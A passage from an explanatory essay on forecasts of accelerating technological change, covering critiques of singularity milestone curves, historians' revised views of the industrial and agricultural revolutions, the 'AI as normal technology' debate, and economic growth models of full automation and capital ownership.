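| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

By Modis's count, none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve had arrived, and he took this as support for the logistic curve. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than his logistic curve had forecast. He now expects the next milestone around 2050–2052.

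Korotayev's formula, extended from the internet in 1995, predicts four milestones by the end of 2026, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts one, but someone defending the curve could count four by listing the smartphone, gene editing, language models and AI mathematics. The method has no rule for deciding between the two counts.

### Who chooses the events

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a timeline of this kind and then questioned it. In his essay *2006* (2007), the turning points approach a date around 2040, each half as many human lifetimes away from it as the last. Modern humans leave Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, and hunters invent the bow 256 lifetimes before it. He asks readers to allow an error of about 10 per cent on each date, which gives a window of some 4,000 years for the bow. Archaeologists have found likely arrowheads in South Africa that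 are more than 60,000 years old, well outside that window.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests that lists of accelerating milestones may reflect only how people remember. Both individuals and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods as they go further back, so that events from two to four lifetimes ago get as much room as those from four to eight. Important events would then always seem to be speeding up, which might explain why there have always been prophets announcing the end.

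This effect can be strong. Suppose that equally important events have happened every 25 years for 6,400 years, with no acceleration. A chronicler divides that time into periods, each half as long as the last, and records one event from each.

| Listed event (years ago) | Gap to the next listed event (years) | Events that really happened in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 128 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 64 |
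| 1,600 | 800 | 32 |
| 800 | 400 | 16 |
| 400 | 200 | 8 |
| 200 | 100 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 |

If each gap between milestones is half the time remaining until the chronicler's present, the apparent rate of milestones is exactly 2 divided by the number of years before that present. This is Korotayev's formula with the singularity at the time of writing. The numerator was 2.054 for Modis's list and 1.886 for Panov's.

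The high R² is also less impressive than it looks. Any list that runs from billions of years ago to recent decades, with events getting closer together, will fit well, and 27 dates scattered at random on a logarithmic scale would typically give an R² of about 0.97. Modis's list is more regular than a random one, but his method encourages regularity. He sorts events into time bins that grow longer by a constant factor towards the past, then treats each cluster of events as a single milestone. He also assumes that all milestones are equally important, so his measure of complexity depends only on the gaps between dates.

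Korotayev had "lots of complaints" of his own about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, but he was persuaded because they had worked independently. Modis was in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's project. Their original lists had no source in common, and most of Panov's sources were Russian. The lists share only one event with more or less the same name and date, yet their formulas are nearly identical.

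This rules out copying and makes one man's eccentric taste an unlikely explanation. But independent lists could also agree because all chroniclers remember the recent past in finer detail. Modis's update is even less independent, since 25 of its 128 events came from ChatGPT, which learned from the same kinds of books.

The singularity dates also depend on the analyst. Panov's own method put the date for his list at 2004, not 2027. Korotayev recalls that the American historian Henry Adams tried something similar with human history in 1909 and got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another. Some of the acceleration must be real, because people invent far more in a century now than in a Stone Age millennium. But the curve's shape and the singularity date could come almost entirely from how people list milestones.

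### Cheaper computing and the rest of the economy

The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), setting aside the milestones to ask how faster computers would affect the economy. He took seriously only the claim that computing would keep getting cheaper, and he saw two possible outcomes. Computers might do much the same jobs very fast and for almost nothing, while everything else carried on as before. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, each of which would then grow as fast as computing. Technical progress in communications, for example, jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990.

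The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much, they spend more on it in total, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks and its contribution to growth fades towards zero. Growth of around 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

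Such a balance may arise because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. John Q (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, added that a haircut or a restaurant meal takes as much labour as it did a century ago. In the comments, the economist J. W. Mason argued that the balance is partly an illusion. Between 2001 and 2011 the official quantity of computers in the United States rose by 133 per cent, but their total value in dollars rose by only 3 per cent. Nearly all the growth in quantity came from statisticians' adjustments for quality. These adjustments lower the measured price and raise the measured quantity by the same proportion, so the elasticity is automatically close to one.

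Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. That is hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics this year. His elasticity argument has held up better. In November he applied it to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, suggesting that AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave most other activities largely unchanged. Investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found this slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but added that no one can be sure.

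Even if Kurzweil is right about how clever machines will become, the objection means that his computing curves do not establish general abundance. It would fail only if machines could also cut hair and cook meals, because then no slow sector would be left.

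## How historians reassessed the agricultural and industrial revolutions

Quiggin asked whether a few fast-improving industries can drive growth in the rest of an economy. Historians have debated the same question about Britain between 1760 and 1840, when cotton spinning was transformed while most people still worked by hand. Their answer affects several of the forecasts, because Hanson's growth modes and Morris's index both use the agricultural and industrial revolutions as models for the next great change. Specialists now think these revolutions were slower and more uneven than the name suggests.

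### How the industrial revolution got its name

Few of the people who lived through the industrial revolution called it that. *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (Coleman, 1989) traces the phrase to French writers of the 1820s and 1830s, who compared new spinning machines with the political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. Friedrich Engels made the phrase central to *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), which he published in German after working in his father's Manchester office.

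The English took another forty years to adopt the term "industrial revolution". They associated revolutions with other countries, and "industry" still mainly meant hard work. John Stuart Mill wrote of "a complete industrial revolution" in 1848, then softened it in later editions to "a sort of industrial revolution". The term became common after 1884, when a publisher brought out the Oxford lectures of Arnold Toynbee, who had died the year before. Toynbee described a sudden catastrophe for English workers.

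That remained the popular view until the 1950s, spread partly by trade unions and evening classes. In the 1970s, as the old mills closed, the industrial revolution came to be seen as a national achievement. It attracted tourists, and Conservative politicians held it up as proof of what free enterprise could do. Coleman found it ironic that economic historians were meanwhile reducing its importance almost to nothing.

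People at the time noticed the growth in manufacturing. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) quotes the magistrate Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1806 that the progress of manufacturing over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". In 1820 the mill owner Robert Owen agreed that productive power had increased enormously, though he said that nobody had the data to measure it. He added that working people could no longer afford even the comforts that their labour used to buy.

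### The growth that shrank

In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that by the early nineteenth century total output was growing by about 3 per cent a year and industrial output by about 4 per cent, faster than ever before.

Deane and Cole had thin evidence for *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*. In a later review of the book, Harley points out that they estimated eighteenth-century farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700, largely from the size of the population. They then explained economic growth partly by population growth, which came close to arguing in a circle. For the early nineteenth century they had estimates of income in money, which they had to adjust for changing prices. According to Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, they chose an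 unsuitable price index, which made growth look much faster than it was.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley each produced lower estimates of British growth during the industrial revolution, which they later combined. Such estimates depend heavily on how large a share of the economy the new industries made up. An industry that makes up 3 per cent of the economy and grows by 10 per cent a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to national growth. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published new annual national accounts that broadly confirmed the lower estimates and showed slightly slower growth still between 1800 and 1830.

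| British growth, about 1801–1830 (per cent a year) | Older estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | about 3 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Output per worker | 1.3 | about 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.3 | 0.19 |

Total factor productivity growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. Economists use it as a rough measure of better methods and inventions.

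On the revised figures, the economy grew 1.8 per cent a year and would have doubled in 39 years, compared with 23 on the older figures. Output per worker would have taken more than two centuries to double, compared with about 54 years. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, yet Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Growth became much faster after 1830, but the acceleration was slow. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the gradualists won this argument two decades ago.

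### What national averages hide

Berg and Hudson thought the gradualists had looked for the revolution in the wrong place, and they objected partly to the data. Historians had estimated the number of people in each occupation mainly from burial records, which seldom give an occupation for women or children. One of the economists who compiled the figures warned that they could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent, even for groups as large as farming and industry. Such errors matter most for total factor productivity, because it is calculated as a remainder and so includes the errors in everything else.

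This objection has had less effect than they hoped, since Broadberry's group used much more data and still found slow growth. Their other argument, that a national average can barely move while the lives of the people it covers change completely, has lasted better. British wool output rose by 150 per cent over the eighteenth century, or less than 1 per cent a year, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent. By these figures, output multiplied by 7.5 in Yorkshire but grew by only a quarter in the rest of the country.

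Berg and Hudson argue that women and children probably played a larger part in manufacturing during the industrial revolution than at any time before or since. The first spinning jennies had a horizontal wheel that was most comfortable for children aged nine to twelve to use. Official statistics and even wage books mostly left out women and children, so studies based on men's wages miss much of what was new.

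Old and new methods also existed together in the same sectors. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills while employing hand weavers who worked at home, and many kept some hand weaving long after power looms were available, because labour was cheap and it spread their risks. Peter Stubs, an innkeeper in Warrington, brewed beer and also made files, which he hardened with carbon from the dregs in his barrels.

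Berg and Hudson add that productivity may even suffer during a transformation, because workers have to learn new skills and early machines break down. They cite evidence that productivity growth in nineteenth-century England came about forty years after a rise in patenting. Slow growth in the statistics therefore does not show that little was changing. A forecaster who waits for a jump in national output could miss the start of the next transition.

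### Engels' pause

British workers waited a long time to benefit from the industrial revolution. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compared output per worker in Britain with the real wage, which is the average wage adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent, with no wage growth from 1800 to 1830. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

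| Growth (per cent a year) | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen named the pause after Engels, who had described it while it was happening. In Allen's explanation, inventions raised the demand for machinery, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Property owners' savings paid for new machines, so rising profits gradually increased the stock of capital. Around the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then rose with output. The pause ended because the machines still needed people to work with them, which would not be true under full automation.

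Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He corrects Allen's figure of 46 per cent to 39 per cent and shows that the size of the gap depends on which wage estimates are used.

| Real wages in Britain, 1780–1840 | Rise (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein's series | 12 |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost of living | 18 |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35 |
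| Gregory Clark | 46.5 |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series, and he still finds that wages lagged. But he argues that workers did not lose their share of national income. That share is

labour share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the economy produces, and Y/L is output per worker. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought, because no good series existed for p. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, which held down the price of what Britain made but helped British workers less, since they did not live on cloth. With the newer series for p, labour's share rises from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it falls to 44.4. Profits still took a larger share than before, but at the expense of landowners.

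In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) keeps his main conclusion that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 while wages became more unequal. Allen and Crafts agree that ordinary people gained very little for about two generations. Crafts estimates that real earnings rose 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820, but he considers that a good result for the time, because the population was growing so fast that wages would have fallen by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

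Their dispute matters now because economists have used Engels' pause as a warning about AI. Crafts thinks it is a poor example, since technology improved slowly in those decades. If he is right, the period shows that machines can spread without making most people much better off, but it offers little evidence about how very rapid automation would affect workers' share of income.

The history of industrial wages shows how easily people mistake conditions during a transition for its lasting outcome. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected wages to stay roughly where they were, for different reasons. Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, about when wages began to rise.

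### From Childe's revolution to thousands of years

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe adapted the phrase "industrial revolution" for farming. In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), he described a "Neolithic revolution" in which people took control of their food supply, and he compared it with the industrial revolution because population grew after both.

Later archaeologists could date the change much more closely, using radiocarbon and the remains of ancient crops. Ripe wild wheat drops its grain, while domesticated wheat keeps it until someone threshes it, which leaves a different scar on the plant. These scars let archaeologists trace the shift from wild to domesticated wheat, which took well over a thousand years in the Near East. All dates below are approximate.

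| Date (BCE) | In the Near East |
|---|---|
| 21,000 | Foragers beside the Sea of Galilee gather and grind wild cereals |
| 12,500 | Foragers called Natufians live in villages for much of the year, without crops or herds |
| 9500 | Villagers plant and store cereals that are still wild |
| 8500 | Domesticated wheat and barley appear, and people begin to herd goats and sheep |
| 7000 | Domesticated cereals are common, and a few villages have thousands of people |
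| 6500 | People leave many of the largest villages in the southern Levant for smaller settlements or herding |
| 3100 | Small states that collect taxes exist in southern Iraq |

More than six thousand years passed between the first planting of crops and the first states, longer than the time from those states to today. Some people also gave up growing crops. Farmers brought cereals to Britain around 4000 BCE, but many archaeologists think that most people there had largely abandoned them within several centuries. They kept their cattle and pigs and gathered hazelnuts instead, and people living this way put up the great stones at Stonehenge.

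Farming was often bad for the people who did it. Early farmers' skeletons tend to show more tooth decay and more signs of poor diet and infection than those of foragers. These signs can mislead, because a disease has to last for some time before it marks the skeleton, so a damaged skeleton can belong to someone strong enough to survive. But height evidence also suggests that early farmers were less healthy. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the height of 167 ancient Europeans with the height their genes predicted, and found that the first farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. Farming populations grew anyway, probably because settled women had children closer together.

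James Scott, a political scientist, argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that farming did not lead people naturally into states. Early states depended on grain because it ripens at a predictable time, above ground, where a tax collector can see it, whereas a farmer can leave a root crop in the soil. These states were fragile, and many of their subjects ran away. David Graeber and David Wengrow went further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), describing peoples who farmed part-time for millennia and large early settlements, such as those in Ukraine around 4000 BCE, with no clear sign of kings. The evidence that these settlements lacked kings is weaker, since it rests largely on the absence of palaces and royal tombs. Still, these societies varied enough to cast doubt on Morris's view that large-scale farming required hierarchy.

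### Sharp on a graph, slow in a lifetime

Many of the forecasters' graphs show farming and industry as abrupt turns. Historians describe changes that began before those turns, ended after them, and reached some regions and classes long before others. The names also came later, with Engels writing of an "industrial revolution" decades after the first cotton mills opened and Childe of a "Neolithic revolution" some eleven thousand years after farming began.

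Both descriptions can be accurate, because they use different scales. If a chart 24 centimetres wide covers the last 12,000 years, each millimetre represents 50 years. The industrial revolution, from 1760 to 1840, takes up 1.6 millimetres, so it looks sudden. But someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been 75 in 1840, and would have seen wages hardly rise over a whole working life. On a chart of the same width covering Hanson's two million years, the period in the table, from the Natufian villages to the first states, takes up just over a millimetre.

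The gradualist findings weaken the case for treating the next transition as a single moment. They do not disprove a long-run acceleration, and the disputes over ancient growth data affect that question more. They also do not refute Hanson, whose formula spreads the industrial changeover over about 430 years. The sharp bend in the growth curve does not show who would gain, how long the losers would wait to benefit or whether some regions would turn back.

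Historians also disagree about what caused the two revolutions. Allen thinks high British wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, while Deane and Cole stressed population growth, better farming and demand at home. Explanations for the start of farming include a steadier climate after the Ice Age and population pressure. Until historians know what set off the earlier transitions, forecasters can't easily check whether the same conditions exist now.

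### The singularity as past event

The industrial revolution may already have been the singularity, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued half-jokingly in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He thought the singularity had happened during the "long nineteenth century" and was over by the end of 1918. He argued that the period had the usual features of a singularity. Technology grew in ways that even geniuses could not extrapolate, railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance, and people came to depend on machines.

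Shalizi even identified markets and modern bureaucracies as the singularity's inhuman minds, because they process information, expand constantly and treat people, including those who make them up, "like straw dogs". He conceded that they are not intelligent in the way people are.

DeLong (2013), who had compiled the output series that Hanson used for his growth modes, developed the idea as economic history in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. He argues that before about 1800 an economy worked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background to wars and kings. Afterwards, changes in how people made and used things drove the rest of history. The years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns of modern life. In rich cities, hardly anyone now farms, weaves or digs,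 as most people always had. But the transition was unfinished when DeLong wrote, with at least a quarter of the world's 7.2 billion people still living much as their pre-industrial ancestors had.

The Industrial Revolution was not a singularity by the usual definition, because no greater-than-human intelligence drove it and people still ran the mills and ministries. The comparison is still useful because it shows that life can change beyond recognition and remain intelligible. Someone from 1750 could hardly have foreseen the society of 1914, but its people worked for wages, paid taxes and argued about politics.

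DeLong's claim that the patterns are now set is harder to accept. He wrote that machines do the physical labour while people do research, teach, nurse, entertain and manage complicated systems of symbols. AI systems have since begun to do some of that work, including research in mathematics. If they go on to do most of it, the division of labour that DeLong took as the result of the singularity would be another stage.

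### A forecast that AI will be a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew on this history for their own forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They reject the idea of a separate, superintelligent species and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

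The word "normal" has confused many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they do not mean mundane or predictable. Their forecast depends on the difference between three stages, not on AI models getting stuck. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an AI code editor, the example in Narayanan's slides on the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Finally, in adoption and diffusion, people and companies take up the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention does not guarantee rapid adoption and diffusion.

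The classic case is electricity in factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Some owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor. Nobody had to shovel coal any more, but Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email* that the electrical parts kept failing and many factory owners preferred to stay with steam. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building.

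Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity sharply. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. David linked the later spread of small motors to a rise of five percentage points in productivity growth between 1919 and 1929. *AI as Normal Technology* attributes the delay to the need to redesign factories, and predicts that AI will meet similar obstacles, including safety requirements and slow organisational change.

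Narayanan added in a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a great many things have to go right before a more capable model changes the economy. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a recognisable society in which people and organisations stay in control, and more and more of their work consists of controlling AI. Wealth could become more unequal, as it has with earlier technologies under capitalism. They call this their median outcome and decline to forecast what comes after it. They say that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

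### The revised position of November 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They announce a new research organisation and place themselves between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to make AI fit existing institutions exactly as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes.

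The new emphasis is on what to do about the obstacles. The years needed for drug trials are a real limit, however quickly AI finds new drugs, so the three researchers want to ask whether trials could be faster. They also call for serious reform of institutions, and consider society's ability to absorb shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. AI has improved very fast at the first kind, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are a clear example. When they had leading AI agents write whole research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. That result could change with the next models, and they intend to repeat the test.

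### Replies to the comparison with electricity

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan compares AI to the internet even though he expects AI to automate ever larger parts of people's jobs, which the internet did not do. Mounk likewise thought that something on the scale of electricity sounded rather abnormal. This is mostly an objection to the name. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She may be right, but its popularity would not be evidence for or against its claims.

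Other critics say that AI is already spreading faster. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. People took up the personal computer and the internet more slowly. Generative AI requires only a phone or computer, which most people already own, whereas a factory switching to electricity had to buy motors and often needed a new building. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. The same economists estimated that generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours, which is closer to the limited use of electricity in factories in 1899.

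The most fundamental objection is that AI could manage its own adoption. Factory owners had to wait for engineers and managers to learn how to design better layouts for electric motors, whereas a capable AI agent might itself rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. New companies might also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones. If so, the forty years reflect how long people took to learn and are weak evidence of how long machines would need.

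This reply is convincing for delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour, but less so for delays with other causes. Doctors must wait months to see whether a drug harms patients, voters and courts take time to decide what they will allow, and an owner with cheap workers may not want to change, as the cotton manufacturers who employed hand weavers did not. AI could therefore transform programming within a few years while hospitals and building sites change over decades. Output across the whole economy might then rise only slowly, as it did in Britain before 1830, even as some occupations almost disappeared.

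## Economic models of a world where machines can do all work

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe exist because people still have to do part of the work. Several economists have asked what would happen if machines could do all of it. They mostly use standard economic growth equations but drop the assumption that capital needs labour.

### Hammers, hands and robots

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive other than labour, such as machines, tools and buildings. At present, capital and labour each make the other more productive. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel point out that a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. As capital grows, each extra machine earns less and each worker, with more equipment, earns more. Saving by the rich has therefore tended to raise wages, and capital's share of income in developed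 countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

Now suppose that machines can do every task, and measure capital in units that each do as much work as one person. Output becomes

Y = A(K + L)

where Y is output per year, K is the number of units of capital, L is the number of workers, and A is what one unit of either produces. An employer can hire a person or rent a machine for the same job. A worker who asked for more than A would lose the job to a machine, so the wage equals A, which is also the return on a unit of capital. Competition of this kind also holds down wages in Hanson's society of ems.

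Workers receive L/(K + L) of all income, a share that falls towards zero as machines multiply. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) compares this to non-Italians collectively earning more than Italians simply because there are more non-Italians.

Growth depends on saving. If people save a fraction s of output and use it to build machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then capital grows by sA(K + L) − dK a year. Once machines greatly outnumber workers, the growth rate settles at

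sA − d

With A at 0.3, s at 0.5 and d at 0.05, the economy grows 10 per cent a year and doubles about every seven years. In ordinary models, growth from saving alone eventually stops because each new machine adds less output than the last. Here every machine adds the same amount, so saving alone can keep the economy growing. The table starts with four units of capital per worker.

| Years after full automation | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
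|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 10 | 13 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 20 | 39 | 12 | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 109 | 33 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 815 | 245 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

Output per worker rises about 160-fold in fifty years and the wage does not move.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

The growth rate in this model is high but constant. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, considers whether growth could keep speeding up. It defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double about every two years and eight months.

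He mainly argues that if AI systems could do research as well as people, they would restart the loop between output, people and ideas, which broke when richer families stopped having more children. A richer economy can always build more AI systems. In the formula above, research raises A, which raises the growth rate. With saving and wear as before, growth passes 30 per cent when A passes 0.7, the point at which a machine produces 70 per cent of its own cost each year.

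In the most thorough survey of economists' forecasts that Davidson found, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. The survey is weak evidence against his view, because the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century figures and did not ask about advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

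He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation highly plausible, since research keeps getting harder while populations level off. This range is too wide to be of much use as a forecast, but the analysis shows that the outcome depends most on how completely AI can replace people in both research and production.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

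The formula Y = A(K + L) describes the economy once machines can do all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition to that point. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do increasingly hard tasks, and workers move to the ones that remain.

Suppose that capital stays fixed at the level Korinek and Suh start from, 4.6 units per worker, while machines become able to do more tasks. Their equations, with their starting values, give these results:

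| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.16 | 91% |
| 61% (the starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

At first automation raises wages, because machines make some things cheap and people concentrate on the rest. Later, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Once machines can do more than about 82 per cent of tasks, the rest cannot occupy everyone, so some people have to do jobs that machines also do. Because these people also compete for the tasks that only people can do, everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

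Building more machines delays the collapse in wages, because additional capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, which they simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines become able to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | Output grows about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up |
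| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up; growth settles at 18 per cent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the rest slowly | Wages collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

The 18 per cent comes from the same formula, sA − d, with A at 0.5, d at 0.1 and a saving rate, s, of 56 per cent. If people saved 27 per cent of output, roughly what the world saves now, the fully automated economy would grow by only 3.5 per cent a year. People might well save more if investments returned 40 per cent a year after depreciation, as they do in the model. But Korinek and Suh chose the value of A as an illustration, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of how fast a real automated economy would grow.

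Whether wages collapse for good depends mainly on whether the list of human tasks has an end. Korinek and Suh think it might, because a brain can do only a finite amount of computing. Even then, workers could recover if machines also did the research. The wage equals A, and A would rise with every discovery. They prove that output and wages both head for infinity once

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is their share of production tasks, and θ measures how far past discoveries help new ones. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder, θ is zero, and machines that do 60 per cent of production need to do only a little over 40 per cent of research. The proof assumes that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, which many economists doubt.

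A falling labour share also does not have to mean lower pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, gives projections to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32.4 per cent higher than without AI, and labour's share of it falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasises that these two changes almost exactly cancel out, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. People who lose their jobs could still suffer large losses, and the two changes may not cancel out after 2030.

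### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, the distribution of income depends largely on who owns them. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt the process. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital raised wages, which limited the concentration of wealth. They think he will probably be right under full automation, because accumulation would no longer raise wages.

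Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorest half of Americans own, and a family home contributes nothing to making robots or software. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income could reach something like 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

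Once machines can do all work, inequality could keep rising. The rich tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. If two equal fortunes grow at 10 and 8 per cent a year, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with their own underused workers.

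Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide, would be "essentially the only way" to stop extreme inequality. They admit that it would be costly, because under full automation anything that reduces saving permanently reduces growth. If a tax lowered saving from 0.5 to 0.4 in the first example above, growth would fall from 10 to 7 per cent, and after fifty years the economy would be about a quarter of the size it could have been. Owners could also move their money more easily. An investor who puts only new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one if returns are 5 per cent a year, but only a year if they are 100 per cent.

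The economist Brian Albrecht replied in January with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He complained of losing track of the argument among so many moving parts, including how fast machines wear out and who actually pays a tax, and went back to supply and demand for capital. Today, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with fewer tools, so they bear part of it through lower wages. Under full automation, when output is A(K + L), the wage is A however much capital there is, so a capital tax cannot lower wages, though it still slows growth.

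Other economists questioned the word "only". After one of them pressed the point on social media, Trammell added a note conceding that a tax on consumption could also even out how much people can spend. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would do this without discouraging saving, but it would let ownership become more and more concentrated. The case for taxing capital itself therefore depends less on living standards than on whether it is dangerous for a few people to own nearly everything.

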